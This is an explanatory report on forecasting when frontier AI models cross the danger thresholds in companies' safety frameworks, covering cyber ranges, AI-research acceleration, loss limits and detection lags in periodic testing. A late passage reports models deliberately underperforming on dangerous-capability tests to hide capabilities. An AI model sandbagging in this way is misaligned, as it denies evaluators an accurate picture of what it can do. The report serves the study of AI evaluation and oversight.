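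Both methods need an estimate of how often the rate of progress changes and by how much, and one or two breaks in about three years are too few for a precise one. The direction of future changes is also uncertain. The equation above treats slowdowns and speed-ups as equally likely, but progress sped up at every break reported here. If that pattern continues, the equation gives too little probability to early crossings, but it may give too much if the speed-ups came from one-off changes in training or from growth in computing power that companies can't sustain.

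## Where the danger thresholds lie and whether benchmarks measure them

The forecasts so far used numerical targets, such as a time horizon of 167 hours or 176 points on Epoch AI's index. AI companies set their danger thresholds in documents called safety frameworks, which rarely contain such numbers. A forecaster therefore has to decide which score corresponds to a threshold described in words, and that decision can move the predicted crossing date by a year or more.

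### How the frameworks word their thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The table gives part of one threshold from each framework.

| Framework | Danger | Wording | Benchmark value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Cyberattacks, "High" level | "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | none |
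| Anthropic, version 3.2 (April 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, lower level | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | none |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Automated AI research | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | none |

The numbers in OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI-research thresholds are rates of progress. OpenAI's threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained "for several months". Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress. Neither threshold specifies a scale for measuring that progress.

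AI companies do not all set thresholds for the same dangers. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI classified its model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold for the stronger result to cross, so Anthropic had to decide separately whether to restrict its model.

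### How words become a range of scores

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". To turn this into a score, a forecaster can use the model of harm in Anterola and colleagues, which multiplies the number of attacks a year $N$, the chance $P$ that an attack succeeds, and the damage $h$ from each success. In simplified form, the threshold is the success rate at which harm reaches a chosen amount $H$:

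$$P = \frac{H}{N h}$$

The forecaster must choose $H$, estimate $N$ and $h$, and then find the benchmark score at which models reach the resulting $P$. Anterola and colleagues set $H$ at \$1 billion a year, a figure from a California law. The other inputs are much less certain. For example, they estimate annual damage from cybercrime worldwide with a 90% interval of \$100 billion to \$1 trillion.

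If $N$ times $h$ is equally uncertain, the critical success rate might be 2% or 20%. If success follows an S-curve with a slope of 0.2 on Epoch AI's index, those two rates are 12.5 index points apart, or 11 months of progress at 14 points a year. More test results would not narrow that gap.

Biological thresholds are harder to convert into benchmark scores. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into stages, from planning to delivery, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. Most AI tests cover planning and laboratory knowledge. If an AI model raised the chance of success in planning from 50% to 100%, its score on a planning benchmark would rise by about as much. But if the remaining stages together succeed once in a thousand attempts, the overall chance of a successful attack would rise only from 0.05% to 0.1%.

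The available results show a similar gap. On a test of practical virology, human experts score about 22% and the best models about 52%. Even GPT-4o, which was below OpenAI's High threshold, outscored the experts with about 30%. Anthropic's trials come closer to covering the whole process. Participants' laboratory plans improved by a factor of 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5, just short of a warning level of 2 set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so nobody can usefully extrapolate from them to predict when the factor will reach 2. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't yet support a numerical biological threshold.

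Loose wording can leave it unclear whether models have already crossed a threshold. Anthropic's higher biological threshold, for example, covers help with weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a literal reading, "many models already" give the help described. It rejected that reading, judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the text.

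Companies sometimes act before they are sure that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic declared its lower biological threshold provisionally crossed in May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability without definitive evidence that it was. To predict when safeguards will be required, a forecaster therefore needs to predict when the company will no longer be able to rule out a crossing. That happens near the bottom of the range of scores where the threshold might lie, so greater uncertainty about the threshold brings the date forward.

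### A cyber test with no rising score

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack described above, on a range called The Last Ones that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

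GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy cyber range, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

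Before GPT-6 Astra, every available score was zero, which was consistent with a crossing within a month or in five years. The jump from zero is less surprising if the attack needs many steps in a row. If each of 32 steps succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole attack succeeds with probability $p^{32}$.

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole attack | Average number of steps completed |
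|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4 |
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

The success rate for a multi-step attack stays near zero until models complete each step quite reliably, but the number of steps they complete rises much earlier. Evaluators who record partial progress can therefore give forecasters a trend to extrapolate. This works less well if one step is much harder than the rest, because every model will stop at that step until one gets past it.

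When models crossed the threshold also depends on what counts as a "reasonably hardened" target. If a network like The Last Ones counts, models could already attack one in April 2026. If the target has to be more like Zero Energy, they could do so several months later, with GPT-6 Astra. AISI considers the Zero Energy results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the level above High. But the models worked with their safeguards off, against a network without active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so a real company might be harder to attack.

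### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's AI-research threshold raises a different problem because it concerns a rate of progress rather than a level of capability. The threshold requires the rate to double, which the policy defines as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

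A rate takes time to measure. If progress suddenly speeds up to $r$ times the baseline, the past 12 months will contain two years' worth of baseline progress only after $12/(r-1)$ months, which is a year if the rate doubles and six months if it triples. A new model's test scores also come after the research that produced it. These delays help explain why the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect".

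On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

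If the threshold has been crossed, it is hard to say when. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than 2x. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July. METR also estimated a factor of 1.9 from Anthropic's capability index, but this estimate is so uncertain that, taken alone, it implies a nearly even chance that the true factor exceeds 2.

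METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR recommended reporting other indicators that would give earlier warning.

A threshold based on a company's expectations can let safeguard builders start early, but it makes the crossing date depend on the company's own forecasts. Anthropic's filing doesn't specify which models the company expects to cause the doubling, or when, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, along with other evidence, from METR's assessment. Without a time limit, a company could meet such a threshold as soon as it believed a doubling would happen eventually. A rule such as "at least a 50% chance within six months" would be easier to apply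 and to check afterwards.

### From time horizon to coding speed-up

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI companies will have an automated coder. It defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group first based its forecast on METR's time horizon, but could not settle which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Even if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach ten years about two years after it reaches one month.

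In 2026, the group gave most weight to another measure, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Time horizon and company revenue still count in the forecast, but less. In the simplest version, the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. One member's central estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The speed-up minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

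This scale makes the threshold much less uncertain. If an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 32 instead of 20, the predicted date moves by less than four months. But the present speed-up is harder to measure than a time horizon. The wait is 13 months if it is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, and 33 months if it is 1.2, the top of the range that METR found in an experiment it considers biased downwards. The new scale therefore replaces much of the doubt about the threshold with doubt about the starting point. This is still useful, because researchers can reduce doubt about the starting point with better experiments today, but they can't observe an automated coder until one exists.

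### A rule based on a fivefold rate

Anterola and colleagues propose a numerical AI-research threshold that all three companies could accept. A company crosses it when its capability score rises at least five times as fast as a fixed baseline over at least three months. If model $n$ has score $C_n$ and release date $t_n$, and the comparison is with the company's record-setting model $k$ releases earlier, the rule is

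$$\frac{C_n - C_{n-k}}{t_n - t_{n-k}} \ge 5 r_0, \qquad t_n - t_{n-k} \ge 3 \text{ months}$$

where $r_0$ is the baseline rate. The baseline has to stay fixed, because a baseline that included recent models would rise with the acceleration and might hide it.

A test of the rule on Claude Mythos Preview used Anthropic's own index. The model scored 161, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the baseline of 16.4 points a year calculated from two older Claude models. The rule's threshold is 5 times the baseline, so Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

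Such a high bar makes false alarms unlikely. Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two points, and a company on the baseline trend gains 4.1 points over three months. Measurement error would make that gain look like a doubled rate about 7% of the time. To make it look like a fivefold rate, the error would have to exceed 16 points, which is practically impossible.

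But large accelerations can go undetected. Anterola and colleagues derive the figure of five from an equivalence between OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds. Three months at five times the baseline and a year at twice the baseline both produce a year's worth of extra progress. But their rule depends only on the rate, so a company that stayed at twice the baseline would never cross the threshold, however much extra progress it accumulated. Anthropic's index was rising at about 29 points a year by November, or 1.8 times the baseline. When Anthropic declared its own threshold met, it was therefore still far below the proposed common one.

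Companies could also avoid the threshold by delaying a release. If a model gained enough in three months to cross it but was released three months late, the measured ratio would fall from 5 to 2.5. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date the model became available inside the company, which might require outside audits. They describe the rule as a minimum, since it detects an acceleration only after it has happened. Forecasting the crossing is harder because it requires predicting how the slope will change.

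### A limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested a limit on a different scale. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use pretraining loss, or equivalently perplexity, as a shared measure for safety standards. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th token (a word or part of a word) in a test text of $N$ tokens, then

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

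A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

A numerical limit avoids ambiguous wording, and loss is more precise than most capability scores. Cotra, of METR, calls loss a natural metric for setting limits. But someone still has to choose the number. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss values. It also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses. A limit just below that value would have given no warning of the progress in between.

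Kaplan, of Anthropic, supports shared measures but sees three drawbacks in a limit on loss. The Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技 sets them out in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026):

- Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
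- Developers could evade the limit at almost no cost, by changing training in ways that make the loss worse without weakening the model.
- A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

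*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149. That 22-point gap equals 16 months of progress at the baseline rate of 16.4 points a year. Even a forecaster who knew exactly when loss would reach a limit could therefore misjudge the models' capability at that point by more than a year of progress.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured how much capability rises at constant loss. Among open-weight reasoning models, scores on Epoch AI's index at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If this also holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. A developer improving by 14 points a year would reach a capability threshold 10 points away in about nine months without the limit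 and 16 months with it, with a range from 11 to 24 months. Ivanov isn't sure the result transfers to the leading companies, especially since a limit would give them a stronger reason to improve the other stages of training.

Loss is also difficult to compare between companies. Their models divide text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token can be higher even if it predicts the text equally well. Measuring loss per character would correct for this, but not for differences in training data. thezvi considers the trend within one family of models useful even if the values aren't comparable between companies.

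Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers than loss is, but tracking them again means dealing with saturated tests, loosely defined thresholds and rates that take months to measure.

### Clean tasks and messy work

Even a threshold defined by an exact score depends on whether the test resembles the work that would cause harm. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks do not resemble real software work closely enough. METR had already listed five differences: software can score the tasks automatically, they involve no other agents, few limit resources, few punish a single mistake, and their surroundings rarely change unless the model changes them. METR also rated its tasks for messiness on 16 factors, and no model in its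 March 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. Today's models are far stronger than the ones in that paper.

METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that models do worse on messier ones. It warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work, because the people it timed lack the background knowledge that employees have. METR defends its approach by pointing to the trend. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons themselves differed greatly. In its original paper, METR argued that within a decade AI agents would be able to do many software tasks that take people days or weeks, even if its measurements were wrong by a factor of 10.

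This is a good answer to someone who doubts that the crossing will come at all, but it is less useful for predicting a date, because a factor of 10 is 3.3 doublings, or a year at the current rate. The error could well be that large. In one comparison that Witkin cites, METR's own engineers fixed problems in their code 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders METR paid to attempt the same tasks. Measured against experienced staff, a model would reach a given horizon 8 to 15 months later than METR's trend implies. Witkin also expects the gap to be wider on long tasks, which would make the true trend slower too.

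For danger thresholds, the correction could make the predicted date later or earlier. A real attacker may face alert defenders and fail because of a single mistake, so a forecast based on a clean test would be too early. But some dangerous work is as clean as a benchmark. A program can check whether a method of breaking into software works, and failed attempts on the attacker's own copy have few consequences. A model that succeeds in only 10% of independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20, so a forecast based on a 50% time horizon would be too late for this kind of threat.

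## Simulations of detecting a crossing through periodic tests

Even with a clear threshold and a realistic test, a company learns of a crossing only when someone runs the test. Nobody knows the true crossing date for real models, so nobody can directly measure the delay in detecting it. In a simulation, researchers specify how capability changes over time, so they know exactly when the crossing happens and can measure how long simulated tests take to detect it.

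### Test sensitivity and detection lag

The first section introduced the 2024 model by Bova and colleagues, in which an AI system never passes a test above its true level of danger. A function $r(u)$, the test sensitivity, describes how readily the tests around level $u$ catch a danger that is really there. If the system's true level is $x$ and the threshold is $L$, the probability that the tests reveal the crossing is

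$$P(\text{detection}) = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\int_L^x r(u)\,du\right)$$

Only tests between $L$ and $x$ can detect a crossing, because the system fails every harder test and passing an easier one doesn't show that it has crossed. The tests have an 86% chance of detecting a system one unit past the threshold if sensitivity is a constant 2 per unit, and a 39% chance if it is 0.5.

The model has two other measures of how well the tests work. The bias is the average detected level minus the true level. With a constant sensitivity $k$, it settles at about $-1/k$, so the detected level is on average half a unit too low when $k$ is 2 and two units too low when $k$ is 0.5. The expected detection lag is an average over only the cases in which the tests detect the crossing.

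In the paper's main illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and the true level rises by one unit per time step. The formula above gives the last column of the table, which counts missed crossings as infinitely long lags.

| Test sensitivity | Crossing never detected | Expected lag if detected | Median lag including misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | almost never | 0.5 steps | 0.3 steps |
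| 0.5 throughout | 8% | 1.5 steps | 1.4 steps |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | 0.5 steps | 0.3 steps |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 steps | 2.9 steps |

The expected lag can be misleading because it leaves out the misses. It is shorter in the last row than in the second, even though the last row's tests are worse and its median lag is twice as long.

If the tests were instead concentrated above the threshold, forecasters would see hardly any trend towards it before the crossing. With a sensitivity of 0.1 up to level 6 and 2 after that, the average detected level is only about 1 when the true level reaches the threshold of 5. The tests still almost always detect the crossing eventually, about one step later than if the sensitivity were 2 throughout.

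Repeating the same tests doesn't shorten the lag in this model, because Bova and colleagues assume that a test that misses a danger once will always miss it. New information comes only from new tests, or from harder existing tests once the system is capable enough to pass them.

### Uncertain progress and competing companies

Evaluators must choose which levels to test before they know how capable the next system will be. If they could forecast its level accurately, they would put all their effort into tests at and just below that level. In practice they rely on past estimates, which are too low. Bova and colleagues find that if evaluators test only close to the estimated frontier, their new tests are also too easy, and the bias grows over time. If danger starts rising faster, evaluators who rely on the old trend also notice the change late.

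If evaluators test only around a distant threshold, they see few signs that the trend is approaching it and may cut their spending on tests. The paper therefore recommends splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and harder ones. It also warns that starting late leaves evaluators less time to build the tests and fewer past results to help them choose which levels to cover.

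In the simulation of competition, companies invest heavily in tests at first but soon cut back as they race to release models. The early investment keeps the estimates accurate for a while, and their bias shrinks. Then AI systems' capabilities exceed what the tests can measure, a large bias appears just past the threshold, and the crossing will probably go undetected. The early accuracy could make a missed crossing more dangerous by convincing people that they understand the risks.

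Bova and colleagues assume, rather than show, that competition causes companies to cut spending. They base this assumption on earlier models of technology races in which companies give up safety for speed. Their simulation shows how detection changes if spending falls.

### A moving window of longer tasks

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) reports a later simulation that uses real data on time horizons and costs. The simulation extends METR's original trend, in which time horizons double about every seven months, and tests a simulated model every three months from 2025 to 2030. The threshold is a time horizon of $2^{20}$ seconds, or 291 hours. Bova describes this as roughly two weeks, which is right for calendar time, but a person working 40 hours a week would need more than seven weeks to work that many hours.

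A full evaluation covers tasks on which the model's predicted success rate is between 10% and 90%. As the model improves, the evaluation shifts to longer tasks. In METR's data, the cost of running a task roughly doubles when the time a human needs to complete it doubles, so each evaluation costs more than the last. Evaluators with only a fraction of the full budget drop the longest tasks first.

Bova compares two ways of estimating capability from the results:

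- The logistic estimator is METR's usual method, which reads the time horizon off a fitted curve.
- The weighted score adds up the success rates at different task lengths and gives longer tasks more weight. It extends the usual practice of reporting the percentage of tasks solved. Its threshold is 62.5, roughly what a model with a 291-hour horizon would score on the full evaluation.

The logistic estimator performed best. Even with large budget cuts, its detection rate rose steeply at the threshold, and it showed no detection lag. The weighted score worked well only with close to the full budget. As the budget shrank, it detected the crossing substantially late and was increasingly likely to miss it for the whole simulated period.

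The difference comes from how the estimators treat tasks that evaluators drop. The weighted score counts them as failures, while the logistic estimator uses only the tasks the model attempted. Suppose the full window runs from a tenth of the model's time horizon to ten times it. The longest tasks are so expensive that a tenth of the budget still pays for tasks slightly longer than the horizon, which is enough for the logistic estimator to locate the 50% point. Under the same assumption, the weighted score would reach its threshold six or seven months late with half the budget and about four years late with a tenth.

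This is a good reason to prefer METR's estimator to a weighted score when money is short, but the full evaluation would be very hard to build. With the same window, testing a model at the threshold would require tasks of up to 2,900 hours, about a year and a half of full-time work. Evaluators would have to write these tasks and estimate how long people take to do them, and the simulated budget covers only the cost of running them.

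### Tests every three months

The time between tests also delays detection, even if every test is perfect. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a test every three months, capability can rise by $3/3.6 = 0.83$ doublings between tests. A model that crosses the threshold just after one test can therefore reach 1.8 times the threshold by the next.

The evaluation itself takes METR at least one to two weeks. Outside evaluators who test only public models face a further delay, because companies use their models internally before releasing them. Brinton estimates in *If it's not safe for the public*, using a METR chart, that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on the company's capability index between late February and late September 2026. At the index's recent rate of 29 points a year, that is a lead of about two months.

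| Delays included | Longest total delay | Furthest past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Three months between tests | 3.0 months | 1.8 times |
| Plus a two-week evaluation | 3.5 months | 1.9 times |
| Plus two months of internal use | 5.5 months | 2.9 times |

Testing monthly would cut the last total only to 3.5 months, because the other delays would remain. A fixed schedule also allows larger overshoots as progress speeds up. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, capability rises by a factor of 1.3 in three months. To limit the overshoot to that factor today, evaluators would have to test about every six weeks.

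Claude Mythos Preview shows how these delays can add up. According to Brinton's account of the chart, most Anthropic employees could use an early version from late February 2026. METR added an early version to its public page on 8 May, about ten weeks later. At the current doubling time, capability rises by a factor of about 1.6 in ten weeks. Anthropic could test the model sooner, so the delay affected people who relied on METR's page more than it affected the company.

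One remedy is to act at a lower score. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one company sets alert thresholds meant to show when a model might reach a danger threshold before the next assessment. For a danger threshold of 96 hours and the 3.5-month delay in the table, the alert would have to be set at about 49 hours, or at about five hours if the safeguard also takes a year to build.

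The same company promises to test a model before first deploying it externally, or when the model has meaningful new capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that testing shouldn't depend on someone noticing a jump in capability, because by then the jump may be too large for the company's safeguards. An alert threshold has a similar weakness, since a single release can cross both the alert threshold and the danger threshold.

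### Recording the crossing as an interval

If a model tests below the threshold on 1 April and its successor tests above it on 1 July, the crossing happened between those dates. Statisticians call this interval censoring. If all dates in the interval are equally likely, recording 1 July as the crossing date is 1.5 months too late on average. Recording the midpoint instead removes that average error but makes the date look more exact than it is.

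A better analysis keeps the whole interval. If $F(t)$ is a forecast's probability of a crossing by time $t$, and the crossing fell between $t_1$ and $t_2$, the forecast gave that result a probability of

$$F(t_2) - F(t_1)$$

If the latest test, at time $t_1$, is still below the threshold, it shows only that the crossing comes later, which has probability $1 - F(t_1)$. Forecasters who drop such cases count only the crossings that have already happened, which makes progress look faster than it is.

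The interval is sure to contain the crossing only if the tests are accurate and cover the strongest models. METR skips some models, so an untested one may have crossed the threshold earlier. The interval should also run between the dates the models became available, not the dates evaluators published the results.

Imperfect tests make the start of the interval uncertain. Suppose each quarterly test independently has a 50% chance of detecting a model past the threshold, and that before any testing, the crossing was equally likely to happen in any quarter. After the first positive result, there is a 50% chance that the crossing happened in the latest quarter, a 25% chance that it happened in the quarter before, and a 25% chance that it happened earlier. If the tests share a blind spot, an earlier crossing is even more likely. The end of the interval can also be wrong, because a noisy test result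 may cross the threshold before the model's actual capability does.

### Assumed progress and assumed errors

Bova's simulated capability follows a smooth trend, without breaks or large jumps between models. The comparison also favours the logistic estimator, because the simulation generates passes and fails from the same kind of curve that the estimator fits. If real success rates follow a different curve, the estimate could be wrong even with many tasks, especially after evaluators drop the longest ones. Bova also gives every simulated model the same slope, although the slopes in METR's data vary considerably.

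The simulation also assumes that evaluators know exactly how difficult each task is, but most human times for the longest real tasks are estimates. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3. On the simulation's seven-month trend, an error that large would move the detection date by about eight months in either direction, even with a full budget. That is longer than the weighted score's delay at half the budget in the example above.

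The sensitivities in the 2024 model are also invented, and nobody has measured them for real tests. Bova and colleagues considered estimating them from evaluations that METR and the safety organisation Apollo Research ran on OpenAI's o1 and other AI models, but decided that the results don't fit their own model closely enough. Real evaluations combine several test suites and can produce false positives. METR also expected its scores for o1 to be too low, because it had little time to set o1 up well.

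Some systems may also hide what they can do. Apollo Research observed models deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities. If more capable models are better at this, tests could become less sensitive as danger rises, and the measured level might even fall while the true level rises. Bova and colleagues call for experiments to check each test's calibration. For example, evaluators could train a model to have a known capability and conceal it, then count how often their tests find it.

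## How past forecasts of AI benchmark crossings turned out

Outside simulations, researchers have to compare forecasts with noisy measurements, and sometimes the test suite has changed since the forecast was made. Most forecasters predict what level a capability will reach by a given date, rather than when it will cross a given threshold, but one kind of forecast converts easily into the other. Because the longest time horizon achieved so far can never fall, a 20% chance that it will exceed 40 hours at the end of 2026 is also a 20% chance that AI will cross 40 hours by then.

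### The longest time horizon of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The record was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra went a little higher because progress might have sped up. In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and on 5 March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

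METR's November update put recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, according to Faisal. If that means 40 hours, the outcome is at Cotra's 80th percentile, so the January forecast was low but not badly wrong. The March correction went too far, since 100 hours is 1.3 doublings above 40 hours, while the January median was 0.7 doublings below it. This result is provisional because the year has a few weeks left and measurements at this level have wide error ranges.

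METR's staff made a similar forecast in an informal poll in late 2025. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 (12 people answered) and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours (10 people). A log-normal distribution with those two probabilities has a median of about 22 hours. They also gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

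That doubt was justified. The November suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Most of its human completion times are estimates. The forecasters were thinking of version 1.0 of the suite, which METR replaced at the end of January.

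The change of suite alone could move the outcome from the edge of Cotra's range to the middle. Each doubling on version 1.0 corresponded to about 1.26 doublings on version 1.1. If the November suite relates to version 1.0 in the same way, its 40 hours would be about 19 to 24 hours on the scale the forecasters had in mind. (METR measured 14 models on both versions. The lower figure uses the line fitted earlier to seven of them, and the higher one starts from Claude Opus 4.5 alone.) Cotra's median would then be almost exactly right, and the horizon would have passed 16 hours but not 32. The conversion is shaky, since the strongest of those seven models had a horizon of only about five hours.

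### How to score a forecast of a date

The simplest check is coverage. Over many forecasts, about 80% of a forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the outcome. But someone who knew nothing could achieve this by making four out of five intervals extremely wide and the fifth extremely narrow, so a good score also has to reward precision.

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a penalty. The rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they really believe. Suppose a forecaster gives probability $p$ to a crossing by some deadline, and let $o$ be 1 if the crossing happens by then and 0 if it doesn't. Two common proper rules are

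$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2, \qquad \text{log score} = -\ln(\text{probability given to what happened})$$

The absolute difference $|p - o|$ is not a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalties are 0.21 and 0.30, so the honest forecast has the lower expected penalty.

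The table applies the Brier score to the METR staff poll. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

| Question | Staff probability | Score if the horizon is 40 hours | Score if it is 19 to 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 16 hours? | 68% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Above 32 hours? | 29% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.09 |

On the November suite the staff did slightly worse than a coin toss. On the converted scale they did well.

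A full forecast of a crossing date gives a probability $F(t)$ for every possible deadline $t$. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for all of them. If the crossing happens at time $T$,

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_0^{\infty} \big(F(t) - \mathbf{1}\{t \ge T\}\big)^2\,dt$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{t \ge T\}$ is 1 from the crossing onwards and 0 before it. The result is a length of time. A forecaster who names a single date with complete certainty and misses by six months gets a penalty of six months, and a forecaster who spreads the probability sensibly around that date gets a smaller one.

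Forecasts of crossings that haven't happened yet can still be scored. A scorer can stop the integral at today's date, which counts only the deadlines that have already passed, or take the log score of $1 - F(\text{today})$, the probability the forecaster gave to no crossing so far. Both scores remain proper. Leaving out the unresolved forecasts would bias the results. For example, the 80% interval in METR's March 2025 forecast for a one-month time horizon begins in late 2028, so any earlier crossing would be a miss. At the current pace, the crossing will come around the middle of 2027. A tally made then would count this forecast as a miss but leave out others from the same period that may still come true.

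### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict several benchmark scores for the end of the year. Epoch AI, the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project reviewed the 421 responses together. The median forecast was nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one.

A forecast's error in points is a poor guide to its error in time. The last column of the table below treats each median forecast as a threshold and estimates when the score would have reached it, assuming steady progress in the log-odds of success (or in the score itself for RE-Bench, whose scores aren't percentages).

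| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Crossing relative to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | less than a month early |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | less than a month early |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 3 months early |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 6 months early |
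| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 13 months late at the 2025 pace |

The forecasters missed by 20 points on Cybench and by only seven on SWE-bench Verified, but the seven-point miss corresponds to twice as much time because scores rise slowly near the top of an S-curve. The 88% threshold may have been out of reach, since Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested on SWE-bench Verified had together solved only 87% of the problems. Some forecasters had argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once they enter the steep part of the curve, but this holds only until the curve flattens.

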